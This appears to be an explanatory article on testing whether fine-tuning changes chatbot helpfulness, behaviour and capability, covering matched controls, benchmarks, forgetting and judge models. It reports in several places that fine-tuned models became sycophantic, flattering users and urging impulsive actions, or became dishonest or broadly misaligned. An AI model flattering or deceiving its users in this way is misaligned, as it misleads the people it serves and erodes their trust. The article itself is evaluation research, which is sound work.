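# Evaluating whether fine-tuning causes unintended changes in chatbot helpfulness and capability

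## What a side effect of fine-tuning is, and how one is looked for

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Companies fine-tune the models behind their chatbots to give them a new skill, stricter limits or a different manner, but the training may also change other things. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because the model had felt too formal. It added that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reported. OpenAI had reason to test for this, because in April it had released an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, and begun to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts,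 fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In June 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to make it, in the company's words, "more fun to talk to", as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.

The *original model* is the model before the fine-tuning under test, and the *tuned model* is the same model afterwards. A *side effect* is any difference between the two that the developer did not intend, whether harmful or welcome. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as an undesired and unexpected effect outside the domain of the training data.

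Finding side effects requires training the model and then measuring it, because people often can't predict them by reading the training data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets. In 63 percent of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data induces, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same datasets. The datasets came from a search for data with surprising effects, so the researchers would probably do better on ordinary data. Still, the problem does occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that training its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest.

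### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with answers worth imitating, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Preference-based fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers, which the developer can either turn into a reward or train on directly.

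OpenAI uses supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. For the GPT-4o update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

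Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 adjustable numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

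The fine-tuning method can affect whether a test finds side effects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune eight open models on thirteen datasets that tend to induce harmful or dishonest behaviour well outside the datasets' own subjects. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed, going from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. The model may be robust, but the researchers suggest that the training may have had less effect on it than on the others, because in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA additions did not touch the part of the network that carries information from one token to another.

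### Capability, behaviour and style

*Capability* is what a model can do when asked in a suitable way, such as solve a problem or recall a fact. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, Ministral-3-14B's score fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points across the thirteen datasets and three tests. The tests used school science questions, mathematical word problems, and instructions that a program can check the model followed.

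*Behaviour* is what a model tends to do by default, such as whether it refuses, flatters, or volunteers a warning. A model may be able to contradict a user but seldom do it. The withdrawn GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour by making it more sycophantic.

*Style* is the form of an answer, meaning its length, layout, tone and stock phrases. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tuned five models to sound warmer, the average answer also shrank from 877 characters to 734, which was a side effect. Shorter answers can also be intended. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported that OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to give more concise and less flattering answers. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the developer was trying to do, so a tester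 needs to have that written down before looking at any results.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has changed a model's safety or its capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned small models on datasets that included multiple-choice science questions, for which the correct output is a single letter. They then gave the tuned models 1,840 unsafe requests. For one model, Qwen-3-4B, the share of answers that an automatic safety classifier flagged as harmful rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent. When the researchers read the outputs of a Qwen-3-4B model tuned on the science questions, they found that most were incoherent single characters, many of which the classifier had marked unsafe. They concluded that the classifier was counting a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

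That may be right, but the model may instead have kept the ability to write a proper reply and only picked up the habit of answering with a letter. That would be a change in behaviour or, loosely speaking, in style. By the definition above, the model has lost a capability only if it fails when suitably asked, and a set of unsafe requests does not test that.

### The before-and-after design

To find a side effect, the tester compares the tuned model with the chat model from which fine-tuning started, because a fault in the tuned model may have been there before. A rival product or the raw network from before any chat training should not be used as the baseline. Companies often bundle several changes into one update, so comparing the new release with the old one measures their combined effect and gives little evidence about which change is responsible. OpenAI tested the parts of its GPT-4o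 update separately and each looked beneficial, but it suspects that they produced sycophancy in combination.

The tester then chooses a fixed set of prompts. To reveal side effects, the prompts must lie outside what the training was meant to change. Domingues and colleagues sorted 3,202 test items into subject areas and left out those that matched the training data, so that a request for malware, for example, did not count against a model tuned on insecure code. If fewer than 100 items remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that dataset.

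The sampling settings must also be the same for both models. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable choice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the temperature shifted safety scores substantially. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, must be the same too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt. A tester who let the system prompt vary could easily mistake such a change for an effect of training.

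Both models then answer every prompt. Answers vary between attempts, so Domingues and colleagues collected ten per open-ended prompt from each model, at temperature 1.0. An answer key, a fixed rule or a judge model (a language model prompted to grade answers) scores every answer in the same way. The scoring rule also has to cover incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues left these out of their behaviour scores, which is reasonable, but the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 26.5 percentage points after tuning. Its behaviour scores are therefore based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

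What the tester wants is the difference between the two scores. Suppose that the original chatbot agrees with a user's false claim in 12 percent of answers and the friendlier one in 20 percent. The raw difference is 8 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues also divide by the room that the original left for getting worse:

Δ = (rate of tuned model − rate of original model) / (1 − rate of original model)

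Here that gives 0.08 / 0.88, or about 0.09. If the rates had been 60 and 68 percent, the same 8-point rise would have given 0.08 / 0.40, or 0.20. The adjustment helps compare behaviours that start from very different rates, but it enlarges changes more when the original model already behaved badly often. In their data, the original models' deception rates were between 46 and 70 percent, so the large values of Δ for deception need to be read alongside the raw differences, which they also report.

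The last step is to estimate the uncertainty of the difference. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws a new set of prompts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recomputes the difference, and does this hundreds of times. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. It shows how much the finding depends on which prompts were in the test, but not how much it depends on the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices of one training run. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and they state that their intervals therefore understate the total uncertainty. A company about to release one particular tuned model can use an interval over prompts, because it wants to know about that model, but anyone who claims that a *kind of data* causes a side effect needs several training runs.

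### The matched control

If the friendlier chatbot makes more factual errors than the original, and the difference is well outside the uncertainty, the company still does not know why. The cause may be the warm tone of the training answers, or it may be further training of any kind. Domingues and colleagues found that average coherence fell in all eight of their models, and that the size of the fall did not consistently correspond to the amount of misaligned behaviour. They interpreted the fall as an effect of fine-tuning itself.

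To separate these causes, the tester trains a *matched control*, a second model tuned in the same way on the same prompts but without the property under study. For the friendlier chatbot, the control would learn from the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a neutral tone. Ibrahim and colleagues used "cold" replies for their control. If the original model errs in 10 percent of answers, the control in 13 percent and the friendly model in 18 percent, then 3 of the 8 additional percentage points come from this sort of training in general and 5 come from the friendliness. The tester can calculate the effect of friendliness from the two tuned models alone, but needs the original to see that the control's error rate also rose.

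Domingues and colleagues had such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, each trained with the same settings and seed as its counterpart. The controls showed almost no rise in misaligned behaviour. This result also addresses the concern that the test prompts were so provocative that any fine-tuned model would have answered them badly.

A control is informative only to the extent that its training replies match the friendly model's in everything but warmth. Rewriting a reply to remove its warmth can also change its length or level of detail, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. A loss that also appears in the control is still a side effect by the definition used here. If both models lose 3 points of accuracy, users of the friendly model still get less accurate answers. The company can use the comparison to decide where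 to look for a remedy, which is in the training procedure if both models got worse and in the content of the data if only the friendly one did.

### Four approaches to measurement

Researchers apply this design in four main ways. *Fixed-answer benchmarks* are sets of questions, such as mathematical problems, whose answers can be checked by a rule or an answer key. They mainly measure capability. *Judge scores* cover replies that have no answer key. A judge model grades how helpful a reply is, or picks the better of two. *Targeted tests of behaviour* look for one suspected change, such as whether a friendlier model more often endorses a user's mistaken belief. *Open-ended comparison* starts without a suspected change. The tester uses software to search for differences between the two models, then checks the candidates it finds. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects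 of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents one such method, and *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) presents another, which does not require access to the fine-tuning data.

Practitioners often combine several of these approaches. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, carried out safety evaluations, had experts converse with the model, and tried it with a small share of users. The test sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It has since called that the wrong decision. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". The dispute is therefore less about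 which approach to use than about what each can establish, such as whether an unchanged benchmark score means that the model is as able as before, or whether a higher mark from a judge model means that the answers got better.

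## The case for benchmarks with fixed answers

Developers often check tuned chatbots on three fixed-answer benchmarks. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K has school math problems with numerical answers. IFEval tests whether a chatbot follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

The main argument for benchmarks with fixed answers is that they need no judge. If fine-tuning makes a chatbot's replies longer or friendlier, a judge model may give them better marks for that alone, but neither change affects whether a number matches the answer key. The tests are also easy to repeat, so a tester can run them on every training run and at several points within each, and an outsider with access to the models can check the result. Because the original and fine-tuned models answer the same items, the tester can compare them item by item. A drop in score is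 also easy to interpret. If a chatbot solved 85 percent of a set of problems before fine-tuning and solves 78 percent afterwards under the same conditions, it now gives fewer right answers to such problems, even if people disagree about the cause.

### How a program scores the answers

A program can score a multiple-choice question without the model writing anything, by taking the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Alternatively, the model writes a reply and the program extracts the answer, for example by looking for a letter after the word "Answer". In both cases, the program then compares the answer with the key.

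In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both methods on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 they had tuned to follow instructions. When the model had to choose between options, they counted the one with the highest average log-probability per token as its choice, because a total would penalize longer options. For written answers, they set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picked the most probable token, and cut the reply off at the first line break. A chatbot that writes a friendly opening line and puts the answer below it therefore gets no credit.

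Written answers to reading questions often differ from the key in wording, so Ouyang and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the reply's words that are in the key) and recall R (the share of the key's words that are in the reply):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One of their test questions asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the answer key is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that scores 1. If a tuned model instead writes "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44", the answer is just as correct, but only three of its ten words are in the key, so P is 0.3, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.46. A chatbot that had only learned to reply in full sentences could lose half its marks.

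Testers often put a few solved questions before the real one to show a model the expected format. This is a *few-shot* prompt, and a prompt without examples is *zero-shot*. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's language model Chinchilla a standing prompt that made it act as a careful assistant, then asked it questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. It abstained on every question. When they added five correctly answered questions to the prompt, its accuracy was 69.1 percent. They had not trained the model between the two tests, so the abstentions reflected its behaviour rather than a lack of capability.

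Fine-tuning can produce the same illusion. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then add code, often containing further answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Few-shot prompts reduced the problem. Scoring the probability a model assigns to each option avoids extraction, but users see only what the model writes, and a model that ranks the right option first may still refuse or ramble when it replies freely.

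A model's score also depends on how the test is worded. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that even reordering the options can change whether a model answers correctly, and they name overfitting to the instruction formats seen in training as one cause. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one version of InstructGPT gave true and informative answers to 75 percent of the questions under one prompt and 38 percent under another, which told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain.

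A tester should count wrong answers separately from replies in which the scoring program could not find an answer, and repeat the test with examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the model still has the ability, and fine-tuning has changed how it presents its answers.

### The alignment tax

The InstructGPT paper did much to establish the practice of checking chatbots for such losses. Ouyang and colleagues first tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then used reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that people preferred. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. But reinforcement learning had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want.

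The largest models had these few-shot scores:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a likely continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
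| French to English (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Wordier answers might explain part of the fall on the tests that require writing, although the prompts showed the expected format. They can't explain the fall on HellaSwag, where the model only chose between given continuations. On RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the score instead rose from 61.4 to 71.1 percent after reinforcement learning. The baseline was the raw GPT-3 network, so these figures measure the effect of turning a raw network into an assistant. Further tuning of a finished chatbot may lower scores by more or less.

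The last column of the table shows the results of the remedy. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some text from GPT-3's pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each step they computed one adjustment to the weights that would raise the reward and another that would improve the prediction of pretraining text, multiplied the second by 27.8, and applied both. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. This recovered most of the lost performance, though in zero-shot tests the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading and translation. On a smaller model, they also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening the penalty for moving away from GPT-3's output probabilities. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

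Glaese and colleagues looked for the same tax in Sparrow, a chatbot they had trained from Chinchilla with human feedback. They tested it on the 14,041 questions of MMLU, recasting each question as a user's message and each answer as Sparrow's reply, because most of Sparrow's training was in that form. They switched off its web search, which would have found many of the questions word for word. They found no significant difference between Sparrow and Chinchilla with the same prompt, and the tuned versions did better on TruthfulQA.

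This is compatible with the InstructGPT result, because Ouyang and colleagues did not use MMLU and the largest losses they measured were in reading and translation, where the model had to write its answer. Glaese and colleagues also froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers during training, which may have protected the model's knowledge.

A third early result is weaker than described. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, proposed training a model on good and bad answers side by side, each labelled as good or bad. They compared this with ordinary supervised tuning of GPT-J, an open model, and wrote that supervised tuning had lowered average performance, possibly because of the alignment tax. Across their 22 test scores, the zero-shot average fell from 40.60 to 40.54. With one example in the prompt, the average did not change, and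 with several it rose from 39.38 to 39.59. The researchers took the scores for the original GPT-J from an earlier publication, so small differences in test conditions could account for all of these changes. They also followed Ouyang and colleagues in mixing pretraining text into the training of every tuned model, which would have hidden most of any tax.

### Forgetting in later studies

The alignment tax is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. Many studies had reported severe forgetting in language models. Harmon and colleagues cite one that found a drop of about 10 percent on MMLU. They suspected that such studies did not reflect how developers train models, so they tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, with larger losses on questions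 about culture and general knowledge and often substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less.

Tuning a finished chatbot is most like the cases where a model that already followed instructions was trained further in reasoning. In these cases, Harmon and colleagues found few losses or gains with small datasets. Results with large datasets were mixed, and no single factor explained them.

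Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the training method matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning at similar performance on the new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. They attribute this to how far each method shifts the model's output probabilities on the new task, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so of the many possible solutions to the new task it tends to find one close to the original model, whereas supervised tuning uses answers from elsewhere, which may move the model much further away.

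Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting under both methods. But their comparison is less suited to isolating the effect of the method, because the released models they compared differed in data and starting points and were not matched for performance on the new task. The InstructGPT experiments fit the KL account less easily, because reinforcement learning caused much of the damage and penalizing the KL divergence itself did not repair it.

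Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a mathematical account that helps explain why pretraining text worked. They distinguish a model that stops producing an old kind of output from one that still produces it but less accurately. They show that with the objective used in supervised tuning, replaying old data changes where training ends up only if it changes the training mix itself. With an objective closer to that of reinforcement learning, replay does not change the ideal end point, but it stops old outputs from dropping out of the small batches on which the model trains.

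*CapTrack* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods on legal and medical data. Supervised tuning on instructions caused the most forgetting in every group of abilities. Direct preference optimisation caused little. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt, caused about as little on average, but it did more damage to some models' ability to follow a required protocol.

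Reinforcement learning may also make a model forget how to solve some problems it has learned. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked training problems that a model had once solved in all 16 of 16 attempts. In 269 of 1,275 later reviews, or 21 percent, the model failed at least one attempt. But a model whose success rate stayed at 98.5 percent would also fail at least one of 16 attempts in about 21 percent of reviews, so chance could account for much of the apparent loss.

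LoRA can cause forgetting, even though it restricts the change to each weight matrix. LoRA tuning caused the loss of capability that Domingues and colleagues measured in Ministral-3-14B. The restriction might still make LoRA cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Because a model usually forgets less when it has learned less of the new task, a fair comparison would have to match the two methods for performance on that task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for the methods they compared.

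### What an average conceals

A small change in the total score can hide many changes on individual items. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly and the tuned model answers 790. The score has fallen by only 1 percentage point, but if 60 items went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the result changed on 110 items, or 11 percent of the test. Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses and gains do not cancel out, since recalling one president does not make up for forgetting another.

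To find out whether the tuned model is worse overall, the tester can use the McNemar test. It ignores the 890 items on which the two models had the same result, because these do not favour either. If fine-tuning had made the model neither better nor worse on balance, each of the 110 changed items would be equally likely to have gone either way, like the toss of a coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

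z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 50) / √110 ≈ 0.95

By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this one could easily be chance. If the tester treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, z would be only about 0.55. Giving both models the same questions lets the tester pair the items, which makes the test more sensitive.

Using a longer test helps more. On a test as long as MMLU, the same 1-point fall with the same 11 percent of changed items would give a z of about 3.6, which is clear evidence of a loss. On a single MMLU subject, which averages about 246 questions, z would be only about 0.5. Glaese and colleagues had this problem when they broke Sparrow's results down by topic, because the topics were too small to tell the models apart.

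A small z does not mean that the 110 changes are unimportant, but some of them may come from guessing rather than fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. With four options, three guesses in four are wrong, so the original model's 200 errors imply about 67 lucky guesses. The tuned model gets 21 percent of all items wrong, so about 14 of those 67 would become errors by chance. By the same reasoning, about 14 of the gains would also be due to chance, which leaves 46 losses and 36 gains.

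Random sampling of tokens also changes which items a model gets right, and the correction does not cover this. If a model solves a problem in 70 percent of its attempts, there is a 21 percent chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it gets the problem right in one run and wrong in the next, with no training in between. Harmon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their counts probably include some of these changes. A simple check is to run the original model twice. If about 100 of the 1,000 items change between the two runs, the 110 changes after fine-tuning are close to what sampling alone would produce. If only 20 change, fine-tuning has probably altered what the model gets right, even though the average barely moved.

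### The objection from coverage

The main objection to fixed-answer benchmarks, which Ouyang and colleagues raised themselves, is that they cover little of what people ask chatbots to do. In their sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, 45.6 percent asked the model to generate text such as a story. Another 8 percent asked for classification, extraction or answers about a supplied text, which are easy to mark against an answer key. Training on test-like tasks also evidently did not make models more useful to customers. When the researchers tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, people preferred the resulting models to a baseline tuned on written demonstrations less than 30 percent of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73 percent of the time.

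Later work supports this. In the *CapTrack* experiments, fine-tuning affected robustness and default behaviour most, and tests of general knowledge captured only part of the damage. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained largely kept their benchmark scores but made more mistakes in conversation.

Defenders of these tests can reply that a benchmark can reveal a loss even if it doesn't resemble ordinary use, and that people who judge ordinary use may miss that loss. In the InstructGPT experiments, adding pretraining text raised the SQuADv2 score from 52.0 to 69.9, yet the people who rated the models' answers to customers' requests were about equally satisfied with and without it. Had OpenAI relied on those ratings alone, it would not have known that the version without the added text had become much worse at reading comprehension. Developers can also widen the coverage, as Harmon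 and colleagues did with close to 100 subject areas, or add tests such as IFEval that check how well a model follows instructions.

A fall in a benchmark score is a good reason for concern, but a steady score is much less reassuring, because a test with an answer key can only detect changes that affect the answers. A model can start flattering its users without getting any worse at mathematics. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had done well on OpenAI's tests before its release.

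## The case for scoring helpfulness with judge models

When a user asks a chatbot for a travel plan or help with an awkward email, many replies would do, so a program can't check them against an answer key. People can rate such replies, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed having a strong language model rate them instead.

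"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" argues that fixed-answer tests miss differences that users notice. It compares LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which the same researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Both models correctly answered an MMLU question by saying that the money supply grows when the US central bank buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna gave a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, picked Vicuna's reply.

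Scores on whole tests could diverge just as much. Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, on only about 3,000 selected conversations. It scored 37.3 percent on MMLU, well below LLaMA-13B's 47.0. But when GPT-4 graded both models' answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10, Vicuna-7B averaged 5.95 and LLaMA-13B 2.61, so choosing a chatbot by MMLU score would have meant picking the one that was much worse at conversation.

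This doesn't make MMLU a bad test of knowledge, and Zheng and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 is a reliable fact-checker. GPT-4 was right to prefer Vicuna's reply, but it called the reply "relevant and accurate" even though the reply claimed that the bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

Judge models are also cheap. Zheng and colleagues paid people $20 to judge 20 questions, so 1,000 judgments would have cost about $1,000. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of 1,000 judgments by a model at about $20, and notes that GPQA, a set of 500 expert-level multiple-choice questions, cost over $120,000 to write. A judge model needs no answer key, so a company can test its chatbot on requests from its own users, which partly answers the objection about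 coverage.

### How a judge model scores answers

For an *absolute score*, the judge receives one prompt and one answer. Zheng and colleagues instructed it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and end with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. The tester then averages each model's ratings. This takes only one judgment per answer, but the ratings are coarse, so two slightly different answers may both get an 8.

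In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Zheng and colleagues asked twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. Asking once per prompt in random order halves the number of judge calls and balances out the effect of position over many prompts. Pairwise comparison takes many calls on a leaderboard because the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of models. A side-effect test compares only the original model, the tuned model and perhaps a matched control, so it has at most three pairs.

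*Reference-guided grading* gives the judge a reference solution along with its instructions. Zheng and colleagues show why this can be necessary with a problem about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, and the two chatbots answered $115 and $295. GPT-4, acting as the judge, correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, then wrote that they added up to $295. When it solved the problem without seeing the chatbots' answers, it got $280. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first, then showed it that solution when it graded.

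In a test on ten math questions, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. With the standard instructions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when the instructions told it to solve the problem before comparing the answers, and to 3 when it was given a solution it had written separately. The sample is small, and the judge's own solution may be wrong, so a tester who has a human-checked solution should use that instead.

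The last method makes absolute scores finer. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, observed that judge models usually gave whole numbers even when told to use decimals, and that one number often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many answers of different quality therefore got the same score. But the judge also assigns a probability to each of the other numbers on the scale, and G-Eval uses all of these probabilities:

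score = Σ s × p(s)

Here s is each possible rating and p(s) is its probability. Suppose a judge grades the answers of an original and a tuned chatbot to the same prompt as follows:

| Rating | Probability for original model's answer | Probability for tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted score | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The most probable rating is 7 in both cases, so the ordinary method would show no difference, but the weighted score falls by 0.4.

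The probabilities of the ratings may not add up to 1, because the judge may give some probability to words instead of numbers. If 5 percent goes to words and the tester ignores this, a score of 7.2 becomes 6.84, which could look like a side effect of fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this with a formula that divides each rating's probability by the total for all ratings. The tester also has to check how the judge splits numbers into tokens. Some models write 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, so the probability of the token "1" covers both the lowest and the highest rating.

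Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments, so they had the model grade each answer 20 times at temperature 1 and estimated each rating's probability from how often it appeared.

The gain from weighting varies. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of news summaries using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Weighting raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the single most probable judgment in 92 of 120 cases.

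With the weighted average, judges also did better in 30 of 40 cases when they gave no reasoning before the score. This is probably because a judge that has just written out its reasons puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the probabilities of the others add little information. A tester who wants weighted scores may therefore do better without the explanation that Zheng and colleagues asked for, except on math problems, where working out the solution first clearly helped.

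### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Three tests from 2023 and 2024 made these methods popular. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions in MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, knowledge of science and technology, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second is the same regardless of how the chatbot answers the first. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

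GPT-4 grades each of the two replies from 1 to 10, and the MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades. To grade the second reply, GPT-4 reads the whole conversation and focuses on the last answer. Zheng and colleagues first split the turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 then sometimes confused what the two chatbots had said earlier. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added the MT-Bench score to a public leaderboard, alongside MMLU and a rating based on 42,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. On that website, users put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

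AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), is a single-turn test with 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo sees both answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60 percent. Dubois and colleagues later added a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

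Arena-Hard is also single-turn, but Li and colleagues chose its prompts to be difficult. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. They drew 250 topics at random from those that scored well and took two prompts from each.

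The judge writes its own answer to each of the 500 prompts, then compares the tested model's answer with that of an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It does this in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns these into scores. It assigns each chatbot a strength θ and assumes that chatbot m beats baseline b with probability:

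P(m beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θm − θb))

Equal strengths give 50 percent, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 55 percent.

All three tests are now mainly of historical interest. Their standard judges are versions of GPT-4 that newer models have overtaken, and GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher. More recent studies have used the same scoring methods with other prompts and judges. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which examines harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the fine-tuning data, used GPT-4o to give each answer two probability-weighted scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence.

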